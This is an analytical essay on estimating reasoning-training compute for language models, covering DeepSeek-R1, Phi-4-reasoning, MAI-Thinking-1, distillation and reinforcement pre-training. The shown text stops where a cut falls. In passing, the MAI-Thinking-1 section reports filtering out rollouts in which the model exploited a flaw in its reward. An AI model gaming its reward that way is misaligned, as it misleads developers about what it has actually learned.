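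Switching to 8-bit numbers, together with the memory this freed, made generation 1.8 times as fast, so Nvidia needed fewer GPU-hours for the same rollouts. The number of operations stayed the same, but an outsider who knew of the switch and converted the hours to operations using the GPUs' peak 8-bit speed would conclude that Nvidia had done twice as much computation.

Precision can also affect what the model learns. The programs that generate rollouts and those that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated limit on its pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. This affects a small part of the model's arithmetic and wouldn't change the FLOP count.

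### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published more about R1 than most developers do about their models, but its pipeline makes the RL stage surprisingly hard to define. The pipeline had five parts:

1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base.
2. It collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct and readable traces, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result. This is the "cold-start" SFT.
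3. It trained the fine-tuned model with a first round of RL.
4. It used that model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 others, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
5. It trained the result with a second round of RL, which produced R1.

The fourth part started again from V3-Base, so R1 doesn't contain the parameter changes from R1-Zero's training or from the first round of RL. Those two runs influenced R1 only through the text they produced.

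DeepSeek's first report on R1, in January 2025, gave no figure for RL compute, so Ege Erdil of Epoch AI worked one out for the R1-Zero run. He took about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout from the report's charts. The report didn't give the batch size. From DeepSeek's earlier work he assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 rollouts each, which makes about 2 trillion tokens in total:

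8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Erdil also used 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but he divided it differently from the figure above. He allowed 4 for generation, because attention takes an unusually large amount of compute in this model, and 4 for the backward pass. He estimated that the reinforcement learning stage took about 20% of the compute for pretraining V3, or about $1 million at pretraining efficiency. He called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty and said half as many questions per step would be quite plausible.

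The *Nature* version of the paper, published in September 2025, gave the actual settings, and its supplement gave the cost. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Creating the SFT data took 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 took 41,000. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 cost $294,000. The figures for R1-Zero and R1 match other details in the supplement, since 512 chips running for 198 hours is about 101,000 chip-hours, and 80 hours on the same chips is about 41,000.

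The early estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP is too high for 101,000 chip-hours. Each chip would have had to average 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is above the peak 8-bit speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ that Erdil assumed. Pretraining V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that pretraining speed, 101,000 chip-hours would give 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

The published settings point to a much lower figure still. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million rollouts in total, while Erdil had assumed 524 million. There were slightly more steps than he assumed, but each had 128 times fewer rollouts.

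| Basis for R1-Zero's RL compute | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | 6.1 × 10²³ | 19% |
| GPU-hours at pretraining speed | 1.25 × 10²³ | 3.8% |
| Published settings, every rollout at maximum length | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.9% |
| Published settings, 8,000 tokens per rollout | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| Published settings, 4,000 tokens per rollout | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |

The third row is close to an upper limit. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that, so R1-Zero can't have generated more than 211 billion tokens, about a tenth of the early estimate. The most realistic figure is probably around 10²² FLOP. Counting the reference model would raise it by a quarter, and counting attention would raise it further.

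These figures depend on what a step is. Guo and colleagues define a step as a single update and give its batch size as 512. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, so the total would be 16 times larger if each of the 10,400 steps had used a new set of that size. The timing supports the definition of a step as a single update. At 16 updates per set, R1-Zero went through 650 sets in 198 hours, or one every 18 minutes. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second, and at that speed a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. If every step had used a new set, there would have been only 69 seconds per set, too little time to generate even 4,000 tokens per rollout at the same speed.

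If the rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, each chip did about a tenth as much arithmetic per hour as in pretraining. One reason is that all the rollouts in a set had to finish before the updates could begin, so a few very long ones could hold up hundreds of chips. Erdil's early estimate was too high by a factor of about a hundred on the number of rollouts, but he also overestimated how efficiently the chips would run, so he came closer on cost than on compute. At $2 an hour per chip, R1-Zero cost $202,000, a fifth of his figure.

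Khatri and colleagues put the compute used for R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. This is a ratio of GPU-hours, which are a reasonable measure of cost. In FLOP, the ratio was probably below 1%.

After the revision, RL compute also seems to have more room to grow. If all of the RL behind R1 took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, RL compute could grow about 5,000-fold, rather than 170-fold, before matching the largest training runs of early 2025.

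### Does R1-Zero's run belong to R1?

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives the whole $294,000 as the cost of R1, as is typical of the press coverage. That figure leaves out the pretraining of V3, which cost about $5.3 million at the same price per hour. More than two thirds of the $294,000 was spent on training R1-Zero, a separate model.

An RL-only count can reasonably leave out R1-Zero, because R1 doesn't inherit its parameters and DeepSeek released the two as different models. R1-Zero acted as a teacher, supplying a few thousand examples, and the count with the teacher is designed to include that. Without R1-Zero, R1's RL took at most 41,000 hours. DeepSeek doesn't say how many of these went to SFT. The second fine-tuning set had about 4.3 billion tokens. Two or three passes over it would take 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or around 2,000 hours at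 pretraining speed, so most of the 41,000 hours were probably RL.

Applied strictly, though, the same argument also excludes the first round of RL, because DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base afterwards. That leaves only the second round, which lasted 1,700 steps. At 512 rollouts per step and 8,000 tokens per rollout, it took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the project's RL compute.

A count of only the second round of RL can't be a sensible measure of the RL that made R1 good at reasoning. The model solved 78.1% of the 2024 AIME problems before that round and 79.8% after it. Its ability came largely from traces that the earlier RL had made possible. A count for R1 should at least include the first round, whose purpose was to produce R1. The case for including R1-Zero's RL run is weaker, since DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero as an experiment to find out whether RL would work without SFT.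 But anyone repeating DeepSeek's process from the beginning would have to do that run too.

### Abandoned runs

None of DeepSeek's figures include the earlier experiments. The supplement mentions trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, which led the team to go ahead with the full-size run. It doesn't list the hours used for those trials.

Khatri and colleagues offer a rare comparison between the compute used in a whole study, more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and in its longest run, 100,000. Most of the rest went into shorter runs that tested one design choice at a time. Counting only the longest run would leave out at least three quarters of the total. The study's purpose was to compare methods, so a company preparing a single model might spend its compute quite differently.

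Failures within a run are harder to classify because it is unclear whether they count as part of it. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts were reaching the length limit. With another method, GSPO, performance sometimes collapsed partway through. They could resume training a model with 8 billion parameters from an earlier checkpoint, but the problem kept recurring on a larger one. The compute used between the checkpoint and the collapse doesn't affect the final model, so it shouldn't count towards a prediction of the model's ability. It still belongs in a budget, and a developer that reports total GPU-hours has probably included it.

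### RL for other purposes

Developers also use RL to make models more helpful, safer and better at following instructions, so one option is to count only RL on reasoning problems. For R1's second round, this would mean splitting a single run of 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek added general instructions and preference rewards in the last 400. The round as a whole mostly improved R1's conversational abilities. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to general instructions, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score hardly changed. But its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, also rose, from 1,746 to 2,029. Guo and colleagues don't report scores from just before the last 400 steps, so readers can't tell which part of the round produced the gains.

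Nvidia ran the two kinds of RL separately, but their effects are still hard to separate. After Ultra's reasoning RL, Nvidia trained both Ultra and Super to follow instructions, using RL for fewer than 120 steps, and scores on reasoning benchmarks rose as well. Super then had RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. This improved its results on every other benchmark Nvidia used except one for following instructions, although neither the questions nor the reward model had been chosen for mathematics, science or code. Nvidia guesses that RLHF helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

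Super had no reasoning RL, so its count is zero if based on the developer's purpose but above zero if based on results. For these models the difference is small in absolute terms. Ultra's RLHF lasted only 30 steps, and the 140,000-hour figure excludes it. It seems best to leave such runs out of the RL-only count when the developer reports them separately, and to include the whole run otherwise, because any split would be a guess.

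### What the compute buys

Once there is a figure for RL compute, the obvious question is how much improvement to expect from more of it. Khatri and colleagues' study is one of the largest public attempts to answer this. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them regularly on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted a curve to the pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

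C is the RL compute so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B determines how sharply the curve rises around C_mid.

For the standard ScaleRL recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted ceiling was 0.61, the exponent 1.92 and the midpoint about 2,500 GPU-hours. With these values, the formula gives 50% of the possible gain at 2,500 hours, 90% at 8,000 and 97% at 16,000. Doubling the compute therefore helps a lot near the midpoint but very little later on.

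The longest run used a larger batch, which moved the midpoint to about 10,900 hours and the ceiling to 0.645. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. According to the fitted values, the model made 93% of its possible gain in the first half of the run and less than 5% in the second.

The ceiling rose to 0.645 when the model could write longer answers, and to 0.71 with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Tan and colleagues describe their results with a power law, in which errors keep falling by a constant proportion each time compute doubles. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate was levelling off near 0.65. A power law may still describe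 the middle of a run well enough, but extending it far beyond the data is risky.

The curve also depends on how the study counts compute. It measures C in GPU-hours on one kind of chip, so faster code or better scheduling can make the curve steeper even if the model needs as many rollouts. C starts at zero when RL starts, so it excludes the model's pretraining and its SFT on 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces.

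That SFT, which the curve leaves out, took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. In most runs, 1,000 RL steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so the standard version reached its midpoint after about 1,700 steps. With 768 rollouts per step and at most 14,000 tokens in each, the RL up to the midpoint took no more than roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than the SFT.

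## Counting supervised fine-tuning and the traces it copies

The compute for SFT itself is easy to count. It involves only a fixed set of examples and a number of passes over them, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with no rollouts, graders or value models. The compute used to produce the examples is harder to count. A person or model had to solve the problems and write down the solutions, and the compute for that can be zero, many times larger than for the SFT, or impossible to find out.

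### Why copying a solution is cheap

Suppose a problem takes about 6,000 tokens to solve, as in DeepSeek's mathematics data. Two passes of SFT over one such trace take 72,000 FLOP per parameter. RL with 16 rollouts of the same length, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 768,000, more than ten times as much.

The model also learns less from each rollout than from the trace. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, so 16 rollouts give at most 16 bits, while SFT provides a target for each of the 6,000 tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this argument for distillation: RL provides a constant amount of information per attempt, while the information from token-level distillation grows with the attempt's length. The argument slightly overstates how much SFT teaches, because many tokens in a trace are easy to predict and teach almost nothing. Its argument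 also concerns methods in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which hold more information than the one token the teacher wrote.

Training on traces saves even more compute on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, RL has to generate about 100 rollouts to find one worth reinforcing, while SFT can train the student directly on a successful trace. The search for that trace happened in another model's training or in the sampling of traces, and the student's SFT compute doesn't include it.

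### Who wrote the traces

People wrote the earliest worked solutions for fine-tuning. Writing by hand uses no FLOP, so for these solutions the count with trace generation equals the RL-plus-SFT count, however much the labour cost. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that relying on human traces is hard to scale and limits a model to what people can demonstrate. People now mostly edit and check traces that models generate. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe using human annotators for Alibaba's Qwen3 models only when a model consistently failed to solve a problem.

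When the traces come from another company's stronger model, the developer usually pays for them by the token. It then knows their price but not how many FLOP they took to generate, because the seller rarely discloses the model's size. The RL-plus-SFT count is often the broadest that anyone can calculate in this case, even though it omits more compute here than in other cases.

Using traces from a sibling model, meaning another model from the same developer, can lead to double counting. The first traces for the largest Qwen3 models came from QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, and Alibaba then used those Qwen3 models to train six smaller ones. Alibaba could in principle publish the compute for every step, but a total for the whole family must count each teacher model's RL compute only once.

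The fourth possible source is the model's own RL checkpoints, as with model A, so there is no separate teacher's compute to add. Generating the traces also takes fairly little compute. The reasoning examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning set total about 4.1 billion tokens, so generating them once with 37 billion active parameters takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Fine-tuning R1 on the full set took about ten times that amount. DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem, which multiplies the generation compute by a factor it didn't publish.

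Many models are fine-tuned on a mix of these sources. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set combined traces from an R1 checkpoint with text from its V3 model, and people checked part of the set.

### Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's small reasoning models show that counting only RL compute can be badly misleading. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes two, each with 14 billion parameters. Phi-4-reasoning was trained with SFT on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without any RL. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a short round of RL on mathematics problems. The RL estimate that Epoch AI published under the name Phi-4-reasoning is actually for the plus version.

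That estimate is simple to reproduce. The RL lasted 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, which makes 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, the visual midpoint of a chart, and got about 460 million tokens:

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (460 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This covers only the updates. Generation and the reference model bring the total to about 6.5 × 10¹⁹.

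The SFT was much larger. The data held 1.4 million examples with 8.3 billion tokens, and some sources appeared more than once, so the model trained on 16 billion tokens in all:

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

So SFT took about 20 times as much compute as RL. Even if every rollout had run to the limit of 31,744 tokens, SFT would have taken more than six times as much.

| Test | Phi-4-reasoning (SFT) | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (SFT and RL) |
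|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.6% | 81.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.8% | 53.1% |

According to Abdin and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus both scored more than 50 percentage points higher than the original Phi-4 on AIME 2025. Phi-4-reasoning had no RL, so most of the gain came with SFT, and its RL-only count is zero. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the count is about 200 times smaller than the likely figure for R1-Zero, yet the model scored higher than the finished DeepSeek-R1, which got 70.4% in the same comparison. A forecaster who plotted scores against RL compute could mistake this for an enormous improvement in RL methods.

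The RL still added 15 points on AIME 2025 with a twentieth of the SFT compute. But the plus version writes answers about 1.5 times as long, and the gains were small or absent outside mathematics. Abdin and colleagues plot 125 steps of RL and chose the 90th as the best, which suggests that the model was already near the highest score it could reach, although the limit on answer length may have held it back. The small amount of RL compute is therefore weak evidence of how much compute the same score would have required without o3-mini's traces.

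The amount of compute o3-mini used to write them is unknown. If o3-mini has N active parameters and wrote each example once, generation took 2 × N × 8.3 × 10⁹ FLOP, which equals the SFT compute when N is about 81 billion. The real amount also depends on how many answers Microsoft discarded. Abdin and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1 and a lower-effort setting of o3-mini as teachers, and ran weaker models on candidate problems to find those of suitable difficulty. Epoch AI's usual method for estimating a model's training compute leaves out such data generation, so it would include the SFT but not the compute o3-mini used.

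### A thousand traces or a million

Two projects from early 2025 seemed to show that SFT for reasoning could be far smaller than this. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 traces from a Google Gemini model. For *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues used about 800 examples. Both models improved greatly at competition mathematics. The s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. Ye and colleagues concluded that the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge and that a few good examples were enough to bring it out.

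Even here, counting only SFT leaves out most of the compute. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 traces from the Gemini model, kept 1,000, and trained on those for five epochs. If the Gemini model had as many active parameters as the student and the discarded traces were as long as the kept ones, generating all 59,000 took about four times as much compute as SFT.

Later work supports part of the conclusion. Abdin and colleagues saw their model pick up the format of a reasoning trace very early in SFT, as expected if a few examples are enough to teach it. But its accuracy kept improving through most of the 16,000 steps, so it was learning more than the format. Yang and colleagues kept the first round of SFT small for the large Qwen3 models to leave room for RL to improve them afterwards. Microsoft's MAI team, discussed below, needed on the order of a million traces to match a teacher.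 A small set of traces can evidently get a capable base model to start reasoning, but developers who want SFT to transfer nearly all of a teacher's ability use many more.

### Distillation against RL on the same model

One can measure how much a teacher saves by training one copy of a model with RL and another on the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The RL copy, trained with almost the same settings as R1-Zero, scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The other copy had two to three passes of SFT on the 800,000 examples behind R1, without RL, and scored 72.6%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) likewise reports that the distilled models did better than the same RL applied directly to the small model.

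DeepSeek didn't publish GPU-hours for either copy, but the settings allow a rough comparison in FLOP. The SFT took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, each RL step took 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the SFT used as much compute as about 2,000 RL steps, and DeepSeek ran more than 10,000. The RL copy therefore took around five times as much compute as the SFT copy and scored 26 points lower.

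This result covers only one RL recipe, though. QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters and was trained with RL, scores 79.5% on the same test in Yang and colleagues' comparison, higher than DeepSeek's distilled student. QwQ-32B's developer may have used a better recipe or starting point. So the experiment doesn't establish that a 32-billion-parameter model needs a teacher to reach 70%.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and did report GPU-hours. They continued training from one checkpoint in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems.

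| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not given |
| With RL added | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the time. The student generated the text itself, as in DeepSeek-V4's on-policy distillation, so the method wasn't SFT on traces. The teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship, processed all of that text. With the 32-billion-parameter teacher, this takes 64 billion FLOP per token, as much as the student's generation and update together. Each token therefore takes about twice as much compute as in RL without a reference model, so the method must have needed far fewer tokens.

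The starting checkpoint had also already gone through SFT on the teachers' outputs, so both rows of results include distillation, and neither includes the compute for that first phase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* compares the 1,800 hours with those of Qwen3's "RL pipeline", and Yang and colleagues write elsewhere that distillation needs a tenth of the GPU-hours of the full four-stage training. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model already trained on a teacher's outputs gains more from further distillation than from RL.

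Yang and colleagues add that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. RL changed neither figure. But each test has 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one problem.

The 1,800 GPU-hours leave out the teacher's RL. Yang and colleagues don't report how many GPU-hours that took, but they say the flagship's reasoning RL lasted 170 steps and raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Distillation saved 16,120 GPU-hours on this one student. If the teacher's training took more than that, and the student were its only use, RL on the student would have used less compute overall, though with a worse result. With six students and the same saving on each, the teacher's training could take nearly 97,000 GPU-hours before distillation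 stopped saving compute. The saving probably varies a lot with the student's size, but whether distillation saves compute overall depends as much on the number of students as on the tenfold difference in the table.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft took the opposite approach with a later model, released in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that the model has 35 billion active parameters and was not distilled from other companies' models. The team tried to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data, and started RL from a mid-trained checkpoint that had not been trained on reasoning traces. At first they simply prompted the model to think before answering. Its reasoning ability can't have come from traces written by a stronger model, so this looks like an ideal case for the RL-only count.

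Even so, SFT plays a large part in the process. At several points, Microsoft AI collected rollouts from the RL run, went back to a mid-trained checkpoint, fine-tuned it on those rollouts and continued RL from there. The team calls this self-distillation and used it to recover from unstable runs, since an earlier RL checkpoint often already contained the fault. The team also used self-distillation to transfer progress to a newer base model, change the prompt format and filter out rollouts in which the model had exploited a flaw in the reward.

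Microsoft AI trained three specialists by RL: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train a single model on traces from all three, with four passes over the data. The science and programming specialist supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because its traces were longer. A final, light round of RL improved safety and style.

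Microsoft AI doesn't give the compute for these SFT runs, but it must have been small compared with the compute for RL. Around a million traces were enough to match the teacher, and using many more risked leaving the model too little variety for further RL. Each RL step trained on between about 7,000 and 12,000 rollouts. If the traces were as long as the average rollout, one pass over a million of them took roughly as much compute as 60 to 110 RL steps, and the RL runs lasted thousands of steps. Generating the traces for self-distillation during RL took no extra compute, because the team reused rollouts it already had.

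### Is SFT on a model's own output a separate stage?

One could argue that self-distillation is part of RL. Its traces come from the RL run, and when the team uses it to recover from a crash, it works much like reloading a saved checkpoint. Microsoft AI found that traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, which suggests that SFT mainly passed on a way of reasoning that RL had already produced.

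The choice of traces affects the result. Rollouts from very early in the run made the model worse, and it needed many RL steps to recover. Traces from the final checkpoint alone led to weaker results once RL resumed, probably because they were too similar to one another. Self-distillation can also combine three specialists or move what they learned to a new base model, which reloading a checkpoint can't do. After such a move, the "model's own" traces come from a model with different pretraining, which is hard to distinguish from a sibling model.

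SFT on a model's own traces may not improve its reasoning. After RL, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on ordinary answers so that users could turn thinking off, and mixed in the model's own traces to preserve its reasoning. Its AIME 2024 score with thinking on still fell from 83.8% to 81.9%. If we classify compute by purpose, at least part of this SFT belongs in another category, although the RL-plus-SFT count would include it.

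Calling this SFT a separate stage makes little difference to the total, but leaving out the RL that produced its traces would be a serious mistake. The strict rule that excludes R1's first round of RL would also exclude all of MAI-Thinking-1's RL except its last, light round, which was mainly for safety and style. A sensible RL-only count has to include the specialists' runs, and probably also runs on earlier base models if their traces helped start the later runs. Including those earlier runs is debatable, since they also served as tests of the training system.

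### Dividing the teacher's compute

When a teacher's traces are used to train models other than its own successor, someone has to decide how much of the teacher's training to count for each model. DeepSeek, for example, trained six distilled models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples. The reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after R1's first round of RL, so the second round doesn't count as part of the teacher's training. The teacher's RL, including R1-Zero's, took very roughly 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. With two and a half passes over the data, SFT for all six students took 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table leaves out trace generation, which took much less compute than the teacher's RL.

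| Share of the teacher's RL counted for each student | 1.5-billion student (FLOP) | 32-billion student (FLOP) | Sum over all six (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 8.6 × 10²¹ |
| One sixth | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²² |
| All | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ |

The case for counting all of it is the same as for model B, whose reasoning depended on A's training. Counting it changes how the 32-billion-parameter model compares with RL. RL on the same base took about 1 × 10²² FLOP, which is five times the compute of the student's SFT but only a little over half of the student's total when the teacher is included.

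However, the six students' totals then add up to four times the compute actually used, because they include the same RL six times. Full allocation is also an unreliable guide to capability. It gives the smallest student almost the same total as the 32-billion-parameter one, but in Yang and colleagues' tables the smallest scores 28.9% on AIME 2024 and the larger one scores 72.6%. The teacher's compute doesn't reflect the limits on what a small model can learn from the teacher.

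Leaving out the teacher's RL gives the right compute figure for someone who downloads the traces and trains a student. The overall sum is also correct if that RL is counted elsewhere, for instance in R1's own total. But, as with model B, leaving it out makes each student's reasoning look as if it took almost no compute.

Equal shares avoid double counting and still give each student some of the teacher's compute. However, they treat a 1.5-billion-parameter model like one of 70 billion, so the smallest student's share is 28 times its own SFT compute. Dividing the teacher's RL compute in proportion to SFT compute would reduce that share to about 1% of the total. It also isn't clear that six is the right number of students. R1 itself started again from its base model and learned from the same examples, which arguably makes it a seventh. Other developers, including Nvidia, have also trained models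 on R1's outputs. If 60 models shared the RL compute equally, the 32-billion-parameter student's total would fall from 4.7 × 10²¹ to 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, long after its training had finished. Fixing the number of students at release would prevent this, but later students would then be assigned none of the teacher's compute.

A teacher's compute is harder to divide among its students when the chain of models is longer. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with Qwen3-8B as its teacher, and one of the runs took only 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Qwen3-8B had learned from larger Qwen3 models, which had started from QwQ-32B's traces. A full count would add the compute for the reasoning training of every model in this chain, and Alibaba hasn't published most of those figures. Dividing the total among students would also require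 knowing how many students each model had. It is more practical to report the student's own compute and name its teacher, and to publish the teacher's compute once, under the teacher's name.

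## Where pretraining ends and reasoning training begins

A model can train on worked solutions long before supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining web pages include solved problems, and mid-training raises their share. The model learns from these solutions in the same way in all three stages, so neither the training procedure nor the compute per token shows where reasoning training begins.

### One solution, three rules

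Take the solution from DeepSeek's fine-tuning data that ends in n = 12, and suppose a developer moves it from SFT into mid-training. Whether the compute for learning it counts as reasoning compute depends on the rule:

- By stage name, only post-training counts. The solution counts in SFT and stops counting when it moves.
- By training objective, only RL counts. The solution doesn't count in either place.
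- By kind of data, all training on reasoning material counts. The solution counts in both places, and would also count on a web page in the pretraining data.

Developers use the names of training stages differently. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two models for programming, puts mid-training under post-training. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of such models, puts the equivalent stages under pretraining. Poolside's mid-training used about 60 billion tokens, 40% of them logic and reasoning data with explicit reasoning traces. For M.1, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, this mid-training takes 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.2% of the model's pretraining compute, but it isn't far below the likely compute for all of R1-Zero's RL.

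How much training the term "mid-training" covers is also unclear. For XS.2, the smaller model, Poolside lists 200 billion tokens of training on longer texts under pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes this kind of training in mid-training, which it estimates at 100 to 500 billion tokens in a typical model. By that definition, XS.2's mid-training would be more than four times as large. The stage's purpose doesn't define its limits either, because sources describe that purpose differently. According to the *Guide*, mid-training prepares a model for RL and isn't meant to teach new knowledge, while *OctoThinker* lists several purposes, including teaching new languages and subjects.

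Dividing training by kind of data avoids relying on stage names, but it requires a definition of reasoning material. If only the logic and reasoning part of Poolside's mix counts, the figure for Laguna M.1 falls to 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Code is hard to classify because a program is often a worked solution without the explanation. Mid-training like MAI-Thinking-1's is also hard to classify, because it favoured science and mathematics but had no reasoning traces. Applied strictly, the rule would also count some pretraining data as reasoning material. If 1% of Laguna's 30 trillion pretraining tokens were worked solutions, they would outnumber the tokens in the whole mid-training mix five to one.

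The training objective used to be the clearest way to separate pretraining from reasoning training, because RL came after all the next-token training. But researchers have also applied RL to ordinary text, with Quiet-STaR in 2024 and several other methods in 2025.

### Rewarding the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their method Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT. It turns next-token prediction into a problem that a model can reason about. One of their examples is a physics text that has reached the words "Electric force grows with charge", where the next word is "size". Training on that word works as follows:

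1. The model reads the text up to that point and generates eight rollouts. In each, it reasons about what might come next and then gives a prediction.
2. A simple rule compares the prediction with the real text. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches what follows exactly and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.
3. The GRPO algorithm updates the model, as it does for mathematics problems.

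Nobody has to write questions or answers, since any text supplies both. But the method takes far more compute per token of text than ordinary training does. Ordinary training takes 6 FLOP per parameter to learn from the word "size". If the eight rollouts average 1,000 tokens, and each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter, RPT takes 8 × 1,000 × 8 = 64,000 FLOP per parameter, more than 10,000 times as much. Dong and colleagues therefore used a small model to pick out tokens that are hard to predict. They trained for 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, or about 256,000 tokens of text, while a single batch in the pretraining of Laguna XS.2 held 24 million.

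Despite its name, RPT was applied after pretraining. Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's traces, and trained it on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They acknowledge both limits and leave base models and general web text to later work.

On the hardest positions in held-out solutions, the starting model predicted the next token correctly 20.4% of the time when it answered directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After RPT, accuracy with reasoning was 23.8%, so a good part of what the model learned was how to reason before predicting a token at all. Some of the gain carried over to ordinary questions. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the score rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, a difference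 of about ten questions, and the lead remained after a further round of ordinary RL.

Dong and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, and its score on those 200 questions fell to 10.7%. RPT scored far higher, but the comparison is probably unfair because the copy had already learned to write long traces and was then trained on short published solutions that have none. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method would teach a base model more.

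### Rewarding the next sentence

Predicting one exact token is a narrow task, because a text can often continue in several equally good ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had the model predict a whole sentence. The model is given either the preceding text alone or the preceding text and the sentence that follows the missing one. It reasons before predicting, and generates eight rollouts per missing sentence.

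Exact matching would fail here, so a second language model judges the predictions. At first it gave a reward of 1 only if the prediction meant the same as the one missing sentence. This was too strict, since some sentences hold a single formula and others most of a proof, and the model often predicted more than one sentence. Li and colleagues then changed the rule to reward a prediction if it meant the same as the beginning of the real continuation. Training became steadier, and the model's answers got longer and better.

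The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, with curated questions and answers added for the mathematics experiments. The model also needed SFT on instruction-following data first, because a base model can't reliably follow the instructions for the task. These are the results for a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters:

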